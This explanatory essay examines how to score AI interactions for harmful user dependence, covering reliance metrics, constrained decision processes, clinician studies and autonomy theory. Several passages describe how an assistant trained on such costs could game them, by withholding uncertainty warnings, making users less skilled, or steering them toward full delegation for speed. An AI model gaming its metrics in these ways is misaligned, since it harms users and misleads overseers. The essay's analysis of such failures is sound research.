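# Distinguishing appropriate reliance from harmful dependence when scoring AI interaction costs

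## Reliance, dependence and cumulative costs

People who regularly use an AI system come to rely on it, acting on its answers and giving it tasks that they used to do themselves or would otherwise have had to learn. Most of this is ordinary tool use, but some of it may leave a person less able to manage alone. Some researchers now want to train or assess AI systems with a penalty for that effect. The penalty is a cost function, which assigns a number to each interaction (or to the state in which it leaves the person), and the aim in training or assessment is to keep that number low. Anyone who writes such a function has to decide which kinds of reliance count as losses and what baseline to compare them with.

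A junior developer who has just moved to a new city might use one assistant for directions across town, for code that uses an unfamiliar library, and for company and reassurance in the evenings. If each use takes ten messages a day, a score based on the amount of use would be the same for all three. But the first could affect whether the developer can find the way without a phone, the second whether they ever understand the code they ship, and the third whether the assistant takes the place of friends.

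Even within one purpose, the amount of use is a poor guide to harmful dependence. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) asked 61 participants how often they used particular functions of satellite navigation and how much they felt they needed it, then had them learn the layout of an unfamiliar virtual environment. Those who reported more need tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.34), while reported use of time and traffic estimates had almost no correlation with performance (−0.002). The correlation for reported use of turn-by-turn directions was −0.23, which was not statistically significant in a sample of that size.

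In coding, the difference between appropriate reliance and harmful dependence can be whether the user asks follow-up questions. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers complete coding tasks with an AI assistant, quizzed them on what they had learned, and later reviewed screen recordings to see how each had used the assistant. Four developers who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who also had it write the code, but then asked questions to check their understanding, averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the results show only that near-identical usage can go with very different learning.

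Emotional support has no obvious unit of use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much support from an AI is too much, and instead looks for qualities such as compulsiveness, exclusivity and lost autonomy. The coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, likewise exclude intensive exchanges of 30 to 100 or more messages on complex tasks unless there is other evidence of dependence.

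### Terms

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or handing it a task. The developer relies on the assistant when they follow its instruction to turn left. Reliance is a behaviour, and the term doesn't imply that it is good or bad. Appropriate reliance meets a stated standard, but standards differ. A common one in decision-making research, quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

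Overreliance is following AI output that is wrong, or using the system for something beyond its abilities. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole. They distinguish overreliance, which is something a person does on a particular occasion, from trust, which is an attitude.

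Dependence is a lasting state in which a person functions worse without the AI, or believes they would. Either can be true without the other. Topete and colleagues' questionnaire measures perceived need, as does the emotional dependence scale in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which also covers distress at being separated from the chatbot. Neither measures how well the person actually functions without the AI. Fondness for an AI is also different from dependence on it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people assigned to active use grew more attached to the AI than a comparison group did, but their self-reported dependency did not rise significantly.

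Dependence is not necessarily harmful. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and found mostly what they call functional dependence, in which people used the tools routinely because they saved time but kept checking the output. The term "harmful dependence" is therefore best kept for dependence that is a loss, to the person or to others, under a given normative standard.

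Ibrahim and colleagues note that overreliance and dependence can each arise without the other. A developer who pastes in one bad patch on their first day has overrelied without being dependent. A driver whose navigation system is never wrong has never followed a bad instruction, but may be unable to cross town without it. More accurate AI therefore reduces overreliance, other things equal, but may do nothing about dependence, and could deepen it by removing the errors that prompt people to think for themselves.

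Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Navigation may again be an example. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. In this very small sample, those who had used GPS more between the tests made less use of spatial memory strategies, such as fixing a place by distant landmarks, at the retest. Some lost skills also matter more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that calculators may slow people's mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and replace one narrow skill. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and affect writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once.

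A person can also fail to acquire a skill at all. Medical educators call this "never-skilling", though *AI as Teammate* (2026) reports that direct evidence of it in clinical trainees is still missing. Shen and Tamkin provide experimental evidence for programmers. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant for two short tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 17% lower, about two grade points, and was not significantly faster on average. A test for deskilling would have missed this effect, because the assisted developers learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had.

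### Costs that add up

The constrained Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model for a cost of this kind. It extends the Markov decision process, a simpler model of choices made one after another. At each step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$. The decision-maker takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

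The constrained version adds a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ at each step and a budget $d$. If $r_t$ and $c_t$ stand for the reward and the cost at step $t$, the problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\big] \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost, with later costs discounted, stays within the budget. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy.

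*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) applies this model to chatbots. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, and there are several costs, each with its own budget. For dependence, a longer step makes more sense, perhaps one exchange or one day, and the state has to include facts about the person, such as how well the developer knows the library. The actions might be to write the function, explain it or give a hint. The reward would be the usefulness of the answer, and the cost would be some measure of lost unassisted capacity, where unassisted capacity is how well the developer performs without the AI.

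Solvers often turn the budget into a penalty. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost is over budget and falls towards zero while it is under, so a budget that never binds has no effect on behaviour.

A cumulative cost suits dependence because a single interaction is rarely the problem, but whether it captures slow losses can depend on the discount factor. Suppose each coding request has a cost of 0.01 to the developer and the budget is 1. Nobody would object to one such request. With a discount factor of 0.999, an endless run of them adds up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.999) = 10, ten times the budget. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same run adds up to only 0.1, and the constraint never takes effect.

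Adding up the scores for separate replies may also be the wrong model. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) argues that long-term emotional harms differ in kind from the harms of a single reply. If so, no such sum would capture them. One alternative is to assign the cost to the person's state, such as the developer's ability this month, and leave individual messages unscored.

Because the formula uses expected cost, it can miss severe harm in individual cases. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that a policy can satisfy its budget on average and still behave unacceptably after certain histories, because low early costs offset high later ones or low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. If each run is one user, a small group can suffer nearly all the harm. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about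 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If each of them had a cost of 100 and everyone else had a cost of zero, the average would be 0.15, well within a budget of 1.

As a remedy, Gan and Mandal require the expected cost from any point onwards to stay under a limit, whatever has happened before. The best policy may then have to depend on the past. In their example, a process starts in one of two states, and both lead to a third state where a single action earns a reward and incurs a cost. Later cost is allowed after one starting state but not the other. A policy based only on the present state has to give up the reward in both cases, while one that also uses the starting state can earn it where the cost is allowed. The same reasoning would apply if a student who came to learn Trio and a contractor who needs it once sent an assistant the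 same request.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that exact accounting against a budget is possible only if the state records how much has already been used. An assistant with no record of earlier conversations cannot determine whether a request is the developer's first or five-hundredth.

### Why the cost is hard to observe

All of this assumes we know $c$, which is hard to estimate because the loss appears late. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a credit-assignment problem. When an outcome such as regret or weaker self-reliance appears weeks after the conversations that led to it, training has no clear way to trace it to particular replies and ends up optimizing for whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval. Single-session tests also miss these outcomes because they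 end before the outcomes appear.

The loss is also hidden while the AI is available. The developer's work looks fine, perhaps better than before, until the assistant goes down. Comparing assisted with unassisted work can mislead, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) shows. Students in its pilot data scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap does not measure AI's effect on the students. Causation can also run the other way. Topete and colleagues could not tell whether GPS weakens people's sense of direction or whether people with a weak sense of direction rely on GPS.

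The loss comes mixed with benefit, often in the same message. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) calls the aim for supportive chatbots "support without dependency", which implies that the two tend to occur together. A reassuring reply may help the developer through a bad evening and also make them less likely to call a friend. Experts do not always agree on how to handle such cases. Clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time.

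### Scoring everything, or nothing

Counting every act of reliance as a cost would avoid these difficulties, but it would give useless assistants the best scores. An assistant that refuses to answer, or answers so badly that nobody follows its advice, would have a cost of zero. A better assistant on a tight budget would have to ration its help, and it would ration traffic reports as strictly as homework answers. Yet time and traffic estimates were the most common use of GPS that Topete and colleagues' participants reported, and they add information that no mental map contains. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject the idea that unhelpfulness is automatically safe. They accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and note that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to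 learn how to write it.

Setting the cost to zero also fails, but less visibly. The score then depends only on the reward, and rewards tend to track what is quick to observe. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who delegated everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, against 24 for the pair who stopped to ask questions. A system rewarded for speed would steer people towards delegating everything, even though the developers who did so scored less than half as much on the quiz as the pair. Repeated use is not suspect in itself, but a cost of zero assumes that it is never harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) urges safety assessors to look for harms that build up through daily use, while explicitly declining to assume that such use is harmful.

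### Measurement, baseline and budget

A usable cost has to fall between these extremes. Setting it involves three separate choices: what to measure, which baseline to compare it with, and how much loss to allow. Disputes about dependence often conflate these choices. The Trio experiment is a convenient example for separating them.

The choice of measure determines what counts as a cost. Shen and Tamkin chose a quiz on concepts, code reading and debugging, though they could have counted questions to the assistant, timed the tasks or asked the developers how much they felt they had learned. They left out code writing, reasoning that an AI query or a web search easily fixes syntax errors, and so made a judgement about which skills are worth keeping. The signals that companies have plenty of are a doubtful substitute for such a test. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a decision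 model for assistants that act unprompted, treats trust, engagement and acceptance as observations that need interpreting, and warns against maximising them automatically.

The baseline is the state or course of events with which the person's actual state is compared. The assisted developers lost nothing compared with what they knew an hour earlier, since they had never used Trio and now knew something about it. But they scored 17% lower on the quiz than developers who did the same tasks unaided. The same quiz answers therefore count as zero cost under the first baseline and a substantial cost under the second.

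The budget sets how large a loss is acceptable once the other two choices are made. A shortfall on one library may be trivial for a contractor who will never open it again and serious for an engineer whose job is to check AI-written code for faults. There may also need to be more than one budget. If the newly arrived developer's directions, code and evening conversations all share one, an assistant can stay within it by reducing losses on directions, where little is at stake, and allowing larger losses in the evening conversations.

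## Appropriate reliance as following good advice

The standard of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice comes from research on automation, including ship navigation systems and industrial controllers. The general principle in that research is that people should rely on a system only as far as its abilities justify. The standard is convenient for training and assessment because anyone with a log of answers and an answer key can use it to compute a cost. However, that cost reflects only decisions to accept or reject advice, so it doesn't measure dependence.

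### Trust and reliance in automation research

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator's job as a by-product of the machine. Parasuraman and Riley note that abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may originate in how someone else designed the system.

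*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit of automation.

Lee and See explain such failures through trust, which they define roughly as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, to understand fully. It is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust tends to produce misuse, and too little disuse. Trust doesn't fully determine reliance, though, because a person may distrust a system and still have to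 use it. Partly for this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, recommends measuring what people do with advice instead of asking how much they trust it.

Calibration to a system's overall ability is also not enough to decide which of its answers to accept. Someone may know that an AI is right 80% of the time but have no idea which 20% of its answers to reject.

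### Three ways to count

In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Since the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. The review identifies three views of how to classify these patterns. Ten studies take what it calls the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

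| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
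| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

An invented example shows how much the choice of view matters. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 50, only the AI is right on 30, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. The person alone scores 60, and someone who always follows the AI scores 80. Someone who always picks the right answer when the two disagree scores 90, which is the highest score possible from choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong on the other 10 questions.

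Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter. A person who never looked at the AI's advice but happened to make the same mistake as the AI on 10 questions would still have 10 cases of "overreliance". A cost based on this count would penalize an assistant for errors it had no part in.

The appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by counting only cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness. It has two measures:

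$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected by following right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

A person who always follows the AI in the example scores 1 on AI reliance (30 out of 30) and 0 on self-reliance (0 out of 10). A person who always ignores it scores 0 on AI reliance and 1 on self-reliance. Both average 0.5, but the first person answers 80 questions correctly and the second answers 60. The two proportions describe behaviour well, but adding them with equal weight would make a poor cost function.

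In the dominance view, Federico Cabitza and colleagues assess whether the technology influenced a decision for better or worse. The labels can be confusing because "beneficial over-reliance" refers to correctly switching to good advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this approach measures the strength of the influence with odds ratios instead of proportions.

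### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

All three views grade a decision by its outcome, which the person couldn't know when deciding. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this confuses judging how likely the AI is to be right with deciding what to do given that judgement. They also point out that it leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet in several such experiments, researchers using the usual definition diagnosed overreliance, because they traced most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong advice.

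Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They call this information the signal, and it consists of the case, the person's first answer, the AI's recommendation and any explanation that comes with it. The ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation.

The framework starts from the reliance level, the probability that someone goes with the AI when the two answers differ:

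$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y_{AI} \mid y_{AI} \neq y_H\,]$$

Here $a$ is the final answer, $y_{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y_H$ is the person's first answer. Cases where $y_{AI}$ and $y_H$ agree are excluded, because nobody can tell which one the person followed. In the example, they disagree on 40 questions.

The person's actual score, $B$, is then compared with three other scores. The rational baseline, $R_\varnothing$, is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the person, which is 80 in the example. The rational benchmark, $R$, is what the ideal decision-maker scores by picking, in each case, the answer that the signal makes more likely to be right. If the signal reveals perfectly who is right, $R$ is 90. The mis-reliant benchmark, $R_m$, is the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the person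 did.

The difference $\Delta = R - R_\varnothing$ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{\Delta}.$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. With a perfect signal, the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level by this standard is 75%. Three imaginary users show how the losses separate:

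| User | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Score | Best score at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 40 of 40 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows with some judgement | 36 of 40 | 82 | 84 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Follows in 30 cases picked at random | 30 of 40 | 75 (on average) | 90 | 0 | 1.5 |

The random follower relies on advice at exactly the appropriate level but gets the worst score, so this person would look well calibrated to anyone who measured only how often users accept advice.

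Now suppose that nothing signals when the AI is right. It is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time, and the best possible score falls to 80. Someone who does this still accepts wrong advice on 10 questions that they had answered correctly. The usual definition counts these as overreliance errors, but they were unavoidable, so a cost function should not penalize them. Because $\Delta$ is now zero, losses have to be measured in points, without dividing by $\Delta$. The random follower loses 5 points by relying too little.

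An interaction cost of one point for each right answer abandoned for wrong advice would reverse this ranking. The person who always follows the AI would get 10 points and the random follower 7.5 on average, even though the random follower gets fewer questions right. Training an assistant to minimize this cost would push users towards resisting advice arbitrarily.

Real signals are usually in between. Suppose the AI says it is unsure in 12 of the disagreements. The person is right in 8 of those and the AI in 4, while the AI is right in 26 of the other 28. The best policy is to follow the AI except when it is unsure, which scores 84. A person who always follows it still scores 80, so the avoidable loss is only 4 points, even though they accept wrong advice 10 times.

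Training a system to reduce avoidable loss could reward it for withholding warnings. If the AI stopped marking its uncertain answers, the avoidable loss of the user who always follows it would fall from 4 points to zero, even though none of the user's decisions would improve. The user is not to blame for missing a warning that the AI never gave, but the system's designers might be, much as in Parasuraman and Riley's category of abuse. A cost for the system should therefore take into account both the information it gave the user and the information it could have given.

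Measuring losses in score is also useful because it accounts for stakes. If neither the person nor the AI has any useful information about a case, every reliance level does equally well, and Guo and colleagues' measure gives no loss. Their scoring rule can also give some errors more weight than others, so that accepting a security hole in a payment system could lower the score far more than accepting a clumsy variable name.

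### What the framework finds in experiments

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not improve results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss in performance. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Telling participants to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, because they needed help recognising its mistakes.

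Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan ran an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from also considering the participants' judgments. Almost every group did worse than the AI alone. The third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have changed how much they deferred to the AI without making them better at spotting its errors.

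These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed data as the whole truth about each case. When every case is unique, this gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight, which can exaggerate the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious estimate.

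*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) also separates how much people rely on AI from how well they decide. In the 100-question example, an interface change that persuaded the random follower to accept all of the AI's advice would raise their score from 75 to 80. An experimenter could correctly report that the new interface improves decisions, even though the person would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

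### Clinicians and chatbot users

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied reliance measures to medical diagnosis, combining four studies with a reported total of 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians gave an initial diagnosis from knee MRI scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. They then saw the output of an AI, which was usually simulated, and gave a final diagnosis.

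Final diagnoses matched the AI's in 79% of cases, mostly because clinicians' first diagnoses already did. They changed their minds in only 8% of cases. When they mishandled advice, they more often rejected correct advice than followed wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues' self-anchoring score, which compares the odds of rejecting correct advice after a wrong first answer with the odds of accepting it, was 2.00 overall. Their automation bias score, which compares the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, was 0.19. An interaction cost that counted only overreliance would have left out the more common mistake.

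The radiologists who read MRI scans look especially stubborn, with a self-anchoring score of 6.94. Campagner and colleagues conclude that they overlooked correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. Under Guo and colleagues' framework, the result reads differently. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so always following it would have gained them about one percentage point. Unless they could tell which of the AI's answers to trust, they lost almost no accuracy by keeping their own. In the ECG study, clinicians were right 56% of the time and the AI 70%, so always following it would have gained them 14 percentage points, and the self-anchoring score there was only 0.96.

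Campagner and colleagues also report an overall appropriate reliance rate of 0.51, but this is weak evidence of poor decisions because their measure depends partly on changes in confidence. When the clinician and the AI are both right, a case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident, and when both are wrong, only if the clinician becomes less confident. In the 100-question example, a person who chose correctly in all 40 disagreements but whose confidence never changed would score 0.40.

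They criticise Guo and colleagues in turn for leaving out the rejection of wrong advice. This criticism is fair for the reliance level, which is only a rate. It does not apply to the whole framework, because anyone who fails to reject wrong advice that they could have recognised will have a reliance loss or a discrimination loss.

A final answer from a chatbot may come out of many rounds of conversation, which makes it harder to tell where a mistake entered. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded how 77 people worked as well as what they produced. Participants ranked survival items in a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, using a chatbot in which the researchers had planted plausible errors. Those with more of the errors in their final work tended to skip the task instructions,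 copy and paste often, and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question, but accepted the false information anyway. Participants who let fewer errors through read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

Such signs could help an assistant notice overreliance as it happens. But they are correlations, and the set-up made some overreliance likely because Liu and colleagues chose time limits that participants could meet only with the chatbot's help. Under that pressure, a person might sensibly accept a few errors in order to finish. Liu and colleagues argue that final results cannot distinguish rational reliance from blind compliance, and a count of pasted passages may not distinguish them either.

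### Where the account runs out

The standard works best for a single decision with a known correct answer, made by someone whose abilities stay the same. The review found that most studies measure one-off interactions, which cannot reveal the kind of dependence that the driver with the faultless navigation system may develop.

Guo and colleagues' framework takes the person's first answers as given, which can make a decline in skill look like an improvement in reliance. Suppose the user who always follows the AI gradually loses the ability to answer the 10 questions that only they used to get right. (Whether and how fast this happens is a separate question.) Their unassisted score falls from 60 to 50, their score with the AI stays at 80, and the best possible combined score falls from 90 to 80. With a perfect signal, the user's avoidable loss falls from 10 points to zero, because they no longer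 have anything to add and always following the AI has become the right policy. A system trained only to reduce this loss could therefore succeed by making its users worse at the task. The review recommends adding measures of deskilling, which it says studies rarely use.

The method also requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. Experimenters can ask for a first answer, but a developer who opens an assistant before thinking about a problem never produces one. The re-arrest experiment suggests that requiring a first answer would change the behaviour under study. Reliance is also often a matter of degree, as Lee and See note, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not yet cover continuous answers. For numbers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which divides how far a person moves from their first estimate by how far the advice was from it. Someone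 who first estimates 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. This measures the influence of the advice but not whether moving was a good idea. A developer who rewrites half of a generated function is even harder to place on such a scale.

Many requests have no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point to life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, where overreliance is harder to detect but may matter more. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, show that the usual test can establish little in such cases. They gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas that reasonable people could disagree about, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, and replies from three AI advisors. The first advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. The second recommended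 the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

When asked whom they would consult, participants most often chose the advisor that shared their reasons but not their decision (40% of choices). They may have wanted a challenge from an advisor with the same priorities. Without an answer key, researchers can't classify following that advisor as overreliance or ignoring it as underreliance. Participants also cared about how much control they would give up, which accuracy-based measures don't capture. They wanted no advisor in 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted, but in 38% when it would act for them.

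Emotional support fits the account least well. A person who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may want comfort, which is not correct or incorrect. Ibrahim and colleagues treat emotional overdependence separately from overreliance on tasks, and describe it in terms of inappropriate attachment and the possible displacement of human relationships. An assistant could cause both without giving bad advice, so we cannot use the quality of advice to set the missing threshold for emotional support.

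## Autonomy as the test of harmful dependence

Even where there is no right answer to check advice against, we can ask whether a person who depends on an AI is still running their own life. Philosophers call this autonomy, roughly the ability to decide and act on one's own values. They disagree about what it requires, and some doubt that independence is the right ideal, so the same dependence can be a serious loss on one account and no loss on another.

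Suppose a piano tuner has let an AI assistant handle all their correspondence for three years. It sends quotes, answers complaints, writes to the tuner's sister every week, and once wrote a letter of condolence to a customer's widow. The letters are good and the tuner is content. But the tuner now finds it slow and unpleasant to write even a short letter without the assistant, and changing provider would mean losing three years of customer records, because no rival product can read them. The tuner clearly depends on the assistant, but the dependence may not be harmful.

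### Endorsement on reflection

One view is that dependence is harmless if the person, having thought about it, wants to live that way. This view draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

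Frankfurt compares three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it but loses, so the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he thought about it. In Frankfurt's view, he still takes it freely, because he has made the desire his own.

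The tuner resembles the willing addict, so by this standard the dependence isn't harmful. If the tuner instead resolved every Sunday to write to the sister personally, but used the assistant every time, the dependence would be harmful even though the assistant's logs might look the same. A satisfaction survey might also miss the difference, because an unwilling user can still think the letters are excellent. The survey would have to ask whether the tuner wants to rely on the assistant this way, and whether they have tried to cut down and failed.

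Many users will never have thought about whether they endorse their reliance on AI. That does not make them wantons, since Frankfurt accepts that people can have the will they want without deliberation. But a researcher who wants to know what they would endorse has to prompt them to reflect, and the prompt may influence their answer.

Losing a skill does not by itself count as a cost. On Frankfurt's account, someone who has unknowingly lost the freedom to do something may have a will as free as before. A writing test would therefore reveal a cost only if the tuner wanted to write alone and couldn't.

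Later philosophers added conditions. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin treats autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's values. On this view, the tuner's approval today is not enough. It also matters whether the tuner could still question the arrangement and act on the answer, which is doubtful if writing each letter alone would take a miserable evening.

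In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it came about. Roughly, it is their own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, and if nothing had impaired their ability to reflect. Suppose the tuner stopped writing because the app always showed a finished draft and hid the blank page behind three menus. A researcher applying Christman's standard would show the tuner that history and find out whether they minded.

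### The standard in Claude's constitution

Anthropic applies a version of reflective endorsement to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it. The central sentence on reliance in Askell and Carlsmith's text is "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

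The word "would" makes the test hypothetical, so Claude has to estimate what the person would think after reflecting, perhaps from a single message. Relying on Claude for a piece of code passes the test if the person just wants the code. Under the constitution, the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest.

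That last clause adds a second standard, the person's interests. The same standard appears in the preceding sentence of the constitution, where Claude is told not to foster excessive engagement or reliance "if this isn't in the person's genuine interest". People can endorse things that are bad for them, so the two standards can conflict. The tuner, who has never asked to write better, seems to pass the endorsement test. It is harder to determine whether the arrangement is in their interest, and the passage has no procedure for finding out. This fits the constitution's general preference for good judgement over strict rules.

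Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such friends because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. This is close to Frankfurt's contrast between the willing and the unwilling addict. Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it for that, but it should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

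Relying on Claude for information must meet a further condition. Askell and Carlsmith accept people depending on doctors and encyclopedias without checking everything, provided the source is reliable and people's trust is sensitive to how reliable it is. If the tuner also took tax advice from the assistant, they might endorse the habit on reflection and still fail this condition, because they would keep trusting the advice even if it got worse.

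None of this produces a number for a cost function, but *Ethics in conversation* (2023) shows how a team might break autonomy into smaller checks. It sets five sub-goals for Dora, an AI voice agent used in healthcare. Dora should not unduly nudge people into behaviour they would not rationally endorse, and should not deceive or misinform them. It should base its decisions on facts that people would consider relevant. People should be able to give informed consent to its use and physically intervene if it malfunctions. These sub-goals are easier to check than autonomy as a whole, but most concern how the system behaves at a given moment, so the tuner's assistant could have met all five on its first day and the dependence would still have developed.

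### When the assistant shapes the answer

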